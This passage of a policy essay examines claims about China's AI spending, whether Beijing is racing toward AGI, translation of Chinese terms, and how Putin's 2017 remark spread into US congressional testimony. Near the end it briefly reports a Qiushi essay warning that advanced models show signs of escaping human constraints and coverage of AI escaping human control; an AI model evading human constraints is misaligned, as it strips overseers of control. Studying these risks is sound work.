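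Military spending was harder to estimate because China does not publish its defense research budget. Acharya and Arnold took the part of the science budget the ministry had left unexplained, supposed that it might all be military, and assumed that AI's share was similar, which gave an upper limit of $2.7 billion. The combined range was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They had very low confidence in the exact figures but were more confident in ruling out tens of billions of dollars a year. They also judged Chinese public spending to be of the same order of magnitude as the American government's planned spending for fiscal year 2020.

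They traced another inflated comparison to a speech by an American general. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson of the Air Force estimated "total spending" on AI systems in China at $12 billion for 2017 and at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this meant government money or research spending. A year later an opinion article in *The Hill* set the $70 billion beside the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, as if the two were comparable.

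Much of the remaining disagreement is over guidance funds, a type of state-backed venture capital fund. Luong explained that the government typically supplies 20% to 30% of a fund's target and seeks the rest from other investors, often state-owned companies and banks. Acharya and Arnold left these funds out of their total because buying shares in a company differs from paying for research. On generous assumptions, they estimated that the funds put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. Adding the upper limits of their total and this estimate gives about $16 billion, which is probably too high because the announced money often never materializes.

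Gregory Allen gave a much higher figure for CNAS (2019), writing that national and local spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He cited at least two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion), but such commitments are not annual spending. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) discussed a $15 billion fund announced by the city of Tianjin, presumably one of those two commitments. They found that the fund did not appear to be a yearly amount, to concentrate on research, or to consist of money actually paid out.

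Colvin and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, could identify only $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American federal spending on non-defense AI research. This is a minimum, and quoting it as China's total would be as misleading as quoting $150 billion. They examined programs that accounted for about 10% of China's non-defense research spending and thought the rest was too opaque for a similar analysis.

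Estimates of military AI spending have changed more. MIT Technology Review concluded from the 2019 CSET study that most Chinese public money for AI seemed to go to non-military research, and that the United States might be spending more than China on defense AI. A later CSET study of more than 18,300 PLA contracts concluded that China's military could be spending as much on AI as America's, or more, South China Morning Post reported. Both governments keep much of this spending secret, so the later finding is a good reason not to treat the 2019 figures as proof that China's military AI effort is small.

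More recent estimates suggest that China's government spends more on AI than America's does, while American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, by the security company Recorded Future, reached this conclusion for early 2025. OODA Loop's *China’s AI ambitions target US tech dominance* projects nearly $100 billion in Chinese spending for 2025, by the state and private companies combined. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI facilities and equipment that year, according to Chan, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

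The Washington Examiner's 2026 article *The US-China AI war heats up* states that China's ruling party has put tens of billions into AI research, "outstripping even the U.S." It bases this on total research spending across all fields, which has reached $1.03 trillion in China and $1.01 trillion in America. The claim about AI may be right, but these totals don't establish it because they also include fields such as medicine, chemistry and aircraft. The article also cites a RAND finding that Beijing wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030, which is about a third less than the plan's target.

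### Reasons to take the plan seriously

The plan still matters with the corrected budget figure, because Chinese industrial policy has often produced results without a large central budget. Local governments and private investors supply much of the money. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that Beijing signals what it wants, localities and investors respond, many projects fail, and the successful ones help the economy grow. China used this method in the mid-2010s to spread internet services through older industries. Singer also reminded American officials that they had underestimated China in energy, 5G networks and industrial robots.

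*China's AI Ambitions*, by the European Chamber, a business group in China, similarly argues that a plan from the top guarantees nothing, but that State Council papers have traditionally set local governments and companies to work quickly. People often cite electric vehicles as an example, and Chan lists them among the industries where China has an advantage that could help it in robotics. Chips are a more direct test, because the 2017 plan named them as a weakness. Chan testified that Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. American export controls, rather than the plan, account for part of this change.

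China's share of worldwide investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Herman wrote that investors were responding to the plan's call, but the State Council published the plan only after more than half of 2017 had passed. Singer attributes the rise to the combination of venture capital, local competition and policy that was already in place.

There is also evidence of waste. Luong quoted a market research firm's finding that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies. Separately, Singer reported that venture funding for Chinese AI startups fell by nearly half in early 2025. This is a serious problem for an approach that relies on private investors to follow the government's lead, and heavily indebted local governments may be unable to make up the difference.

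### How well the quotations hold up

The plan is usually summarized as China wanting to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is accurate enough. Senator Budd's phrase "the global leader" is slightly stronger than the text but defensible. The European Chamber's "dominant global player" goes too far. So does Mahmood's description of an ambition "to overtake the United States", because the State Council set no goal relative to any named country. Leading the world would mean passing the United States, but that is an inference and speakers should present it as one. The claim that China pledged $150 billion of public money is wrong.

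Americans who quote only the 2030 goal make the plan sound more threatening by leaving out its admissions of weakness, its many proposals for hospitals, farms and traffic, and the laws it promises. A summary can also make the plan sound too harmless. Chan told Congress that it was geared toward using AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. That describes most of the text but omits the section on military-civil fusion, although Chan mentioned the Chinese military's interest in AI separately.

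How well the plan supports a speaker's argument depends on what the speaker wants. West's case for more research money holds up reasonably well after the correction, because a rival that prioritizes basic research is a reason to look at one's own research budget, even if the rival's spending is a few billion dollars. The plan is much weaker support for removing rules on AI, because the State Council wanted China to have its first AI laws by 2025 and more comprehensive ones by 2030, the year it hoped to lead the field. Someone who favors deregulation could answer that Chinese laws are easier on companies than American ones would be. The evidence for that would have to come from the laws themselves, and Recorded Future judged that Chinese regulation probably slows developers who make products for the public. Singer, writing about AI Plus, thought Americans might be tempted to respond by cutting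 back guardrails on advanced AI, and told them they didn't need to.

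## Do Chinese leaders say they are racing to superintelligence?

In 2017 the State Council set out to make China the world's main center of AI innovation, a goal broad enough to cover many kinds of progress. Some Americans have since made the narrower claim that China is racing to build AGI or superintelligence. Neither Xi nor the State Council has declared such a race in their main published statements. But the claim has some basis, because Chinese company founders talk openly about AGI and the government's newest five-year plan includes a term that could be translated as AGI.

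### Two claims without a Chinese source

In November 2024, Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which had just called for an American AGI program in its annual report, and he also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. The reporters, Martina and Tong (2024), printed an ellipsis after the quoted words, so they may have cut a reason that Helberg gave. In ThePrint's version of the article, he also argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This argument explains why a race would matter, but it isn't evidence that China has entered one.

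USCC's chapter on AI, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, mentions AGI only in its recommendations, though any evidence the commissioners could publish that China was pursuing AGI would have belonged there. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, looked at the whole 793-page report for Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely did not assert that China was definitely not pursuing AGI, but asked why the commissioners would have left out solid evidence if they had it. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

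The commissioners did document a large, well-funded Chinese effort in AI generally, including chip subsidies, new data centers and military purchases. They also described the surprise that ChatGPT caused in China's AI industry. Their key findings said that China wanted to become "a world leader in science and technology", and their abstract mentioned programs "to dominate technologies of the future". Both phrases refer to technology as a whole. The commissioners also reported that about 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and that Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, thought there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. A government determined to reach AGI first would have had good reason to concentrate those resources.

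Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is even less well supported. When intelligence officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things," according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which retells a 2026 account in *The New Yorker*. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026).

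Futurism slightly overstates its evidence when it says an official concluded Altman had "made it all up". The official only called the claim a sales pitch, which could have been based on a rumor. Altman may have heard a garbled account of the 2017 plan, for example. But an official who hears of a secret foreign program needs a source, especially when the person describing it is asking for public money to compete with it.

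### What Xi told the Politburo

Xi has led two Politburo study sessions on AI, on October 31, 2018, and April 25, 2025. At these sessions, an expert lectures the members and Xi gives instructions. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary.

In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific and industrial change. He said that developing it faster was an important way for China to win the initiative in global technological competition. This is a kind of race argument, since he gave competition as a reason to speed up. He also told officials to study AI's potential risks and keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. The published summary of his remarks mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

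The instruction to "face up to the gap", which Pottinger and Chhabra quoted to Congress, comes from the 2025 session. Xi wanted more work on basic theory, high-end chips and basic software. In the same remarks, he told officials to emphasize applications. He also said that AI had brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers early and respond to emergencies. The full remarks are still competitive, because Xi also wanted China to hold the initiative in both developing and governing AI. But someone who hears only about the gap might think he was urging officials to race toward a single goal, when much of what he asked for was wider use of AI.

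Pottinger also quoted the phrase "extraordinary measures". It appears in the recommendations for the next five-year plan that the party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025, where it refers to achieving breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The phrase is fair evidence that China wants to stop depending on foreign suppliers, including for the chips and software that AI needs, but poor evidence of a project to build AGI.

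### AI Plus and the new five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, a policy covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could meet these targets with existing models if enough people and businesses used them. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the policy and compares it to Internet Plus, a 2015 program to spread internet services through the economy. Transformer considers the policy's most urgent purposes to be raising economic growth and coping with an aging and shrinking population.

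The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is better evidence for the view that China wants AGI. In it, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. Transformer interprets the cautious wording as a sign that the government has not committed to a specific approach. "Explore" is weak compared with the percentages in AI Plus, and the phrase sets no date. Still, this is the country's main planning document, and anyone who quotes AI Plus to show that Beijing has no interest in AGI should also quote this later plan.

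The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which Transformer translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". English speakers usually reserve "AGI" for human-level machines, but a Chinese official can use the Chinese term for any system with many uses, including an ordinary chatbot.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", and to preventing its risks. The following month, the Beijing city government used the term in the title of a policy on computing power, data, large models and their uses. Translating it as "AGI" makes the city appear to be pursuing human-level machines. "General-purpose AI" fits better, because the policy mostly supported the kinds of models that companies were already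 building.

The phrase in the five-year plan is harder to translate. By 2026 Chinese companies had been selling general-purpose models for years, so the government hardly needed to explore paths toward them. It probably meant something more advanced, though not necessarily AGI as Altman or Helberg would define it. Chinese writers have a separate term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), which the government did not use in this phrase.

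### How specialists weigh Chinese texts

Specialists on Chinese politics give some Chinese texts much more weight than others, depending first on who wrote them. Xi's instructions and Central Committee documents set the direction for the whole state, the State Council directs ministries and provinces, and each ministry plans for its own field. Professors and company founders speak only for themselves, even if the state employs the professor or owns part of the company.

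A statement's audience also affects how far it can be trusted. AI Plus, like the 2017 plan, sets priorities for officials, so if the State Council put misleading priorities in it, officials would work on the wrong things. A vice premier speaking to foreign investors is freer to say what they want to hear. This is only a rule of thumb, because Chinese leaders know that foreigners read their domestic documents, and those documents contain plenty of propaganda.

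Specialists also consider the outlet and the exact wording. Party newspapers and journals publish leaders' speeches, but also articles by officials, scholars and staff, so an article in an authoritative journal is not necessarily policy. Officials repeat approved phrases so faithfully that a new phrase may be more significant than a vivid one. A missing phrase can also be significant, but Xinhua usually publishes summaries of Xi's remarks rather than transcripts, so the absence of "AGI" from a summary is weaker evidence than its absence from the full text of AI Plus.

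The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, according to Transformer. Because the agency is powerful and was writing for Chinese readers, the comparison is good evidence that economic planners think of AI as a general-purpose technology. It is weaker evidence of the views of the armed forces, which the agency does not run.

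Zhu Songchun, a scientist who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and belongs to China's national political advisory body, made a more alarming statement in 2023. He proposed that the country treat AGI as a modern version of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. An American arguing for an AGI Manhattan Project could quote this proposal accurately. But Zhu was asking the government to start such an effort, which suggests that it had not yet done so. His institute would also benefit from the effort, much as Altman's company would have benefited from American money.

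### The dispute over China's aims

Many specialists think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI applications. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that AI Plus fits this pattern. Kyle Chan, who told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI, also says Chinese developers are racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, which he attributes partly to policy and partly to the constraints companies face.

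Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, sees a practical reason for the government's approach. China has strong industries, a lot of sector-specific data and many moderately skilled engineers, but fewer advanced chips and less capital than the United States, so it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to put all their resources into ever larger models. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

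Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, makes the strongest version of this argument. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also co-wrote the research on which much of Transformer's article is based, so his judgment and the article's are not independent. Rendall and colleagues are more careful. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public", and they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that suggests otherwise.

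That report described how people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two of China's best-known AI developers, have also said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer.

Such talk has become more specific. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Chinese laboratory leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet expect superintelligence. Wu's speech is an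 exception, and other companies may follow.

The state also supports AGI research directly by backing Zhu's institute, whose Chinese name includes the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng*. But Zhu's route to AGI differs from the usual American one. Zhu doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks a true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, agrees that AGI needs a body. A Chinese institute can therefore be serious about AGI without joining the contest Americans usually imagine, in which the side with the most chips wins.

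Those who believe in a race have a good reply to the specialists. China wants to lead the world in AI, and if the most advanced AI turns out to be AGI, it can't lead without building AGI. On this view, it doesn't matter that AI Plus omits the term, because private companies are already working on AGI and the government can take over their projects if they succeed. The Chinese state has more power over its companies than the American government has over OpenAI, so a founder's ambition could quickly become national policy.

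This argument is reasonable, but it is about what China will do later, so it does not support Helberg's claim about the present. It also depends on Chinese leaders measuring leadership as Silicon Valley does. If they measure it by the number of factories, hospitals and government offices that use AI, they may be content to let American companies pay for the most expensive research and then copy the results.

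Steve Hsu, an American physicist who has long warned about China's scientific strength, met investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. According to a comment by the essayist Gwern, which Obsolete reprinted, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race and a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up within a few years of any breakthrough. Hsu also found that nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on training a single model without clear approval from the top. These impressions are second-hand and two years old, and Chinese companies have become more ambitious since. They are also less reassuring than they sound, because they describe a plan to win eventually.

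### What China could hide and what it could not

An official program to build AGI might be secret. The party does not publish most of its internal documents, and it could conceal military contracts, the purpose of a laboratory or a new training method. China developed the atomic bomb it tested in 1964 in secret, under the code name Project 596. But the project needed large facilities that American spy planes and satellites could photograph, and the American government announced the coming test about two weeks before it took place.

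Training the most advanced AI models also takes large facilities, so a state effort to reach AGI by the American method would probably have to gather much of China's best computing power in a few places. Transformer finds that the government has made no concerted move to do this. Rendall and colleagues write that neither country has yet imposed secrecy and control over technology like that of the nuclear arms race.

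The government has built a lot of computing capacity. According to USCC, the government set a target in October 2023 of raising the national total by about half by 2025. Its largest project places data centers in western provinces, where land and power are cheap, to serve the crowded east. By June 2024 the government had put about $6.2 billion into the project, and companies and other investors had added more than $28.4 billion. At least 16 local governments had also offered companies coupons for subsidized time at state-run data centers, where officials had pooled scarce advanced chips.

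Transformer's point about centralization needs some qualification, because the coupons show that local governments have pooled chips, though they did so to share them among many companies. The national network that will link the western data centers is similarly meant to make computing power available across the country for a variety of uses. One would expect this from a government that wants AI everywhere, and it is a slow way to train one enormous model.

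Private spending supports the same conclusion. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026 is more than ten times total Chinese government and private spending on the western data centers up to mid-2024. The comparison is rough because the years and purposes differ, but no plausible correction would make the Chinese figure larger.

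Spending shows what China is doing more reliably than what it wants. American export controls have kept many advanced chips out of the country, and a government that badly wanted AGI might spend little on training because it couldn't buy enough hardware. Figures for data centers inside China also leave out some of the computing power that Chinese companies use. According to USCC, several have rented time on restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers, including a company in Australia that set up data processing for Chinese customers. Even a complete count would not show what the computing power is for, because the same data center can train a new model one month and run a shopping assistant the next.

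Military records are also inconclusive. A CSET study that USCC cites found 119 AI contracts among almost 2,000 that China's armed forces awarded between April and November 2020. More than half of the 119 were for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance. None of the study's categories suggests an effort to build general intelligence, but the contracts were unclassified and predate ChatGPT.

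The evidence therefore makes a large, centralized Chinese AGI program unlikely in the period it covers, but does much less to rule out a small one. The public would be more likely to notice the effects of a policy change than to learn about it from a speech. For example, Chinese companies might stop releasing their best models for anyone to download, leading researchers might stop publishing, or the government might reserve the most advanced chips for one project.

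### Quotations that reassure

Advocates of restraint quote Chinese leaders too. They cite Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 as a sign that China would accept limits on AI. Ding said that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control, and he warned against disorderly competition between countries.

English versions of the remark differ slightly, but the meaning is clear enough. It calls for some caution because Ding was addressing foreign politicians and executives the day after Trump's inauguration, when China wanted to look like the more responsible power. The remark is also weak evidence that China would slow down. Ding did not offer to, and a driver checks the brakes in order to drive fast. The remark shows that a senior Chinese official was willing to say in public that safety should accompany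 speed, not that China was offering to negotiate.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is stronger evidence because the journal's main readers are party officials. The essay, published in November 2026, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay also warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints.

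The wording is less certain than Ding's. The Chinese phrase is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), usually translated as "intelligence explosion", but jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". "Intelligence explosion" is an established English term for runaway self-improvement, so the usual translation may make the argument sound more American than it was. The warning about human survival does not depend on how the phrase is translated.

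The essay is limited evidence of policy. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in the party's position, and it does not call for slowing AI development. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so its editors may also have had foreign readers in mind. The same caution about inferring government policy applies to this essay as to Zhu's proposal for an AGI project, although *Qiushi* has more authority than a single scientist.

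Other evidence makes it more likely that the concern is real. Obsolete quotes Sheehan's view that a party document from July 2024 was the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership. The following April, Xi asked for warning and emergency systems in front of the Politburo, where he had no foreign audience to impress. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried researchers at Anthropic. This evidence doesn't rule out a race. Anthropic's leaders warn about losing control of AI while building some of the world's most powerful models, and Chinese leaders could do the same.

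China's record on military AI is mixed. In November 2023 it attended Britain's AI safety summit and agreed to a shared approach to identifying risks, but the same month it declined to support an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to the USCC. In 2021 it had urged all countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, but made an exception for "legitimate national defense capabilities", which is how nearly every army describes its own weapons. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting.

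The American and Chinese accounts of Xi's meeting with Trump on November 19, 2026, match less well. Trump said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's published record is short and gives little more detail. So far, the evidence that Xi agreed to guardrails comes mainly from American officials, and the claim needs a Chinese source as much as Helberg's did.

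## How does a quotation spread from a speech to a hearing?

Putin made his remark about the ruler of the world during a school lesson in Yaroslavl, and almost nine years later it appeared in a footnote in David Feith's Senate testimony. Nobody recorded every step in between, but news outlets translated the remark slightly differently, so a later writer's wording often shows which translation they started from.

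### From the lesson to the headlines

RT published its English report on the day of the lesson, September 1, 2017. The headline put "Whoever leads in AI will rule the world" in quotation marks, which made an editor's paraphrase look like a translation. The sentence quoted in the article was longer and worded differently. The article also included Putin's comments on dangers, monopoly and sharing. Thirty-five minutes later RT added paragraphs on the lesson's other subjects but kept the headline.

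The Associated Press distributed the other main translation, which Fox News and other outlets reprinted. Quartz, a business news site, also used it, keeping the warning about a monopoly and noting that Russia had little presence in mainstream AI research. Anyone who read past the headlines in the first few days could learn most of what Putin had said.

Headlines moved further from Putin's wording. On September 4 the technology site The Verge tweeted that "the nation that leads in AI" would rule the world, where Putin had said "whoever". The blog Afflictor reproduced the tweet. The same day, Elon Musk tweeted his prediction of a third world war, beginning with "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science". China thus entered the discussion three days after Putin spoke, and Musk named it before Russia.

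Another headline, *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, replaced leadership with owning the best technology. It ran in The War Zone, a site about military affairs. The writer quoted RT's version of the passage in full, then quoted the Associated Press's version of the sentence about "colossal opportunities" as though Putin had made the point twice. The writer also stated that Putin was not specifically discussing military uses of AI, then quoted his prediction about drones. These mistakes suggest that the writer pieced together English reports without the Russian original.

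Meyer's correction in *Fortune* also appeared on September 4. But its headline, much like RT's, had Putin saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, so people who saw only the headline got the claim without the correction.

### From think tanks to Congress

The day after Meyer's article, an op-ed on the CNAS website quoted Putin's sentences about AI being the future and about the ruler of the world, but left out the sentence about opportunities and threats that comes between them in RT's report. The op-ed put "Putin said" there with no ellipsis, so a reader cannot tell that anything is missing. The author agreed with Putin and mentioned having already written a report on the subject for Harvard's Belfer Center, so Putin's remark was a chance to draw attention to finished research.

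*Russia, AI, and the future of war* (Levine, 2017), an article for the news site Axios, also used the remark to introduce a Belfer Center report. It restored what Putin had said about sharing, and Levine wrote that Putin's more reassuring comments "were lost in the din". But the article dated the lesson to September 2, a day late, and CNAS repeated the error when it posted the article on its website.

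The remark had entered the academic literature by May 2018. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), a paper for the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with it in RT's exact wording, but keeps only the sentence about threats and leaves out the parts about monopoly and sharing. The paper presents the remark as a sign of a growing belief around the world that AI will be critical to work, society and military power. This use is sensible because it concerns what people believe and doesn't depend on any Russian plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, another think tank, also posted the paper. Its preview stops after "the ruler of the world", so a visitor who doesn't click through sees the quotation and none of the analysis.

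Other writers applied Putin's remark to China. GZERO Media's *Whoever becomes the leader in [artificial intelligence] will become the ruler*, a short item from 2018, used the line as its headline but said Putin "likely knew that he would not be that leader". It then described the contest as one between the United States and China.

Congress didn't need Putin's remark to reach the same conclusion. In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Subcommittee on Information Technology, reported on a series of its hearings. They were particularly concerned that "an authoritarian country such as Russia or China" might overtake the United States, yet their chapter on American leadership relies on American witnesses and statistics and quotes no Russian or Chinese official. Ian Buck of Nvidia had told the subcommittee's *Game Changers* (2018)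 hearing that other governments were "aggressively raising their research funding" while America's was relatively flat, and an Intel executive made a similar complaint. Hurd and Kelly's main recommendation was more federal money for research. Nvidia and Intel sell chips that AI researchers buy. The two executives may well have been right, but their claims reached an official report much more directly than Putin's remark did.

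People can also carry an idea into government without quoting anyone. Hurd and Kelly cited Ben Buchanan, then at the Belfer Center, on AI and cybersecurity. He later became a technology adviser in the Biden White House. Transformer, relying on reporting by WIRED, lists Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra among those behind the 2022 controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Feith brought Putin's line into a Senate hearing in June 2026 through a footnote. The footnote's sentence about threats matches RT's wording, not the Associated Press's or CNN's, so it probably comes from RT, perhaps through the 2018 paper or a similar source. If so, Feith, who was warning senators about China, quoted Putin in a translation by Russia's state-funded broadcaster. The translation is fair, so this did no harm, but few people in the room could have known where the words came from.

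Outside Congress, publications kept quoting the remark without its context. Vanian (2022), in *Invading Ukraine has upended Russia's A.I. ambitions*, wrote that Putin had called AI the future and then "added that" its leader would rule the world. This omits the same passage as the CNAS op-ed, and it appeared in *Fortune*, which had corrected the record in 2017. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, published more than eight years after the lesson, presents RT's headline as Putin's "2017 statement" and counts it as "triumphalist rhetoric". The article makes a good point, since a Russian government-backed center had put the country three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. But it treats a forecast about "whoever" leads as a Russian boast. By July 2026 the remark was TechRadar's quote of the day.

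### Why the qualifications disappear

The famous sentence is only fourteen words long in English and makes sense by itself. Putin's comments about monopoly and sharing need another sentence to explain what someone might monopolize, so writers cut them to save space. The sentence about threats interrupts the move from AI as the future to AI as the source of world power, which is probably why two writers removed it, five years apart.

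The line is also a convenient opening. The CNAS op-ed, Levine's article, the 2018 paper and Vanian's article all quote it in their first paragraph. An opening has to interest readers quickly, and a careful account of what else Putin said in his talk to schoolchildren would slow it down. By the time there is room for qualifications, the writer has usually moved on to budgets or weapons.

Writers who copy quotations from one another also copy the mistakes, and most American readers can't check the original Russian or Chinese. The common translations of Putin's remark are good, but the problem is more serious when a translator had to choose between terms, such as "general-purpose AI" and "AGI", because readers of the English don't know there was a choice.

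Corrections seem to spread less than the claims they correct. There is no count of how many people read Meyer or Levine, but *Fortune*'s own later article suggests that the correction had little lasting effect. Corrections are also hard to quote. "Putin said that a monopoly would be undesirable" is accurate but unlikely to appear on a quote-of-the-day page.

American slogans spread in the same way, sometimes faster. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that within days of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing a powerful model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". The phrase needed no translation or named author to spread. It refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which convinced many Americans that they were falling behind.

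Once an argument is familiar enough, speakers can drop the quotation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Neither remark refers to anything a Chinese leader had said, so checking the wording of old quotations would not have affected either.

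### What three studies found

For CSET's *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million American press articles published from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted an article as using the "Competition" frame if AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". They found 1,702 uses of this frame, more than twice as many as for any of the other three they studied, which concerned killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. But more than 95% of the articles about AI used none of the four frames.

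As a share of articles about AI, the Competition frame peaked in 2015, two years before Putin's remark and China's 2017 plan, then fell and leveled off. The two quotations therefore did not start the talk of a race or return it to its earlier peak, though they may have given it better-known sources. Putin and Xi were among the politicians mentioned most often in articles using the four frames, but Imbrie and colleagues did not count how many of those articles quoted them.

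PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the largest single source of the Competition frame, with 380 uses. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for 509 of the frame's 1,702 uses, or about 30%. Companies and other organizations evidently wrote much of this language themselves. The frame also covers ordinary business rivalry, such as a "battle" between two software companies, so these organizations weren't necessarily warning about China.

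Imbrie and colleagues also suggested that competitive language among foreign policy specialists may have encouraged the general press to use it too. That would fit how Putin's remark spread through think tanks. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from comparing the new search with an earlier study of only three outlets, and the two sets of publications are very different.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the race argument from 2017 to 2025. One of them also wrote Transformer's article, which draws on the same research. The paper compares testimony, advertisements, essays and lobbying papers with the policies their authors wanted. Perhaps its most useful finding is that the argument stayed much the same while the conclusions changed. Biden's officials used the race with China to justify keeping chips from China. Trump's White House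 adviser David Sacks used it to defend revoking Biden's AI order, and argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology.

A history like this can establish who made the argument, when they made it and what they asked for, but it is weaker evidence of whether they changed anyone's mind. In 2021, for example, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called for tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, and in October 2022 the government imposed sweeping controls. Some of the same people worked on both. The commission may have influenced the decision, or officials may have reached the same view from their own intelligence. Researchers looking for race arguments will also find plenty, and may overlook companies that asked for the same things without mentioning China.

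Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach used thematic analysis, sorting passages by the ideas in them and looking for ideas that recur. Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies promote American values by building it. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

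The study includes an example of a qualification disappearing between two congressional hearings in the same series, with no translation involved. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

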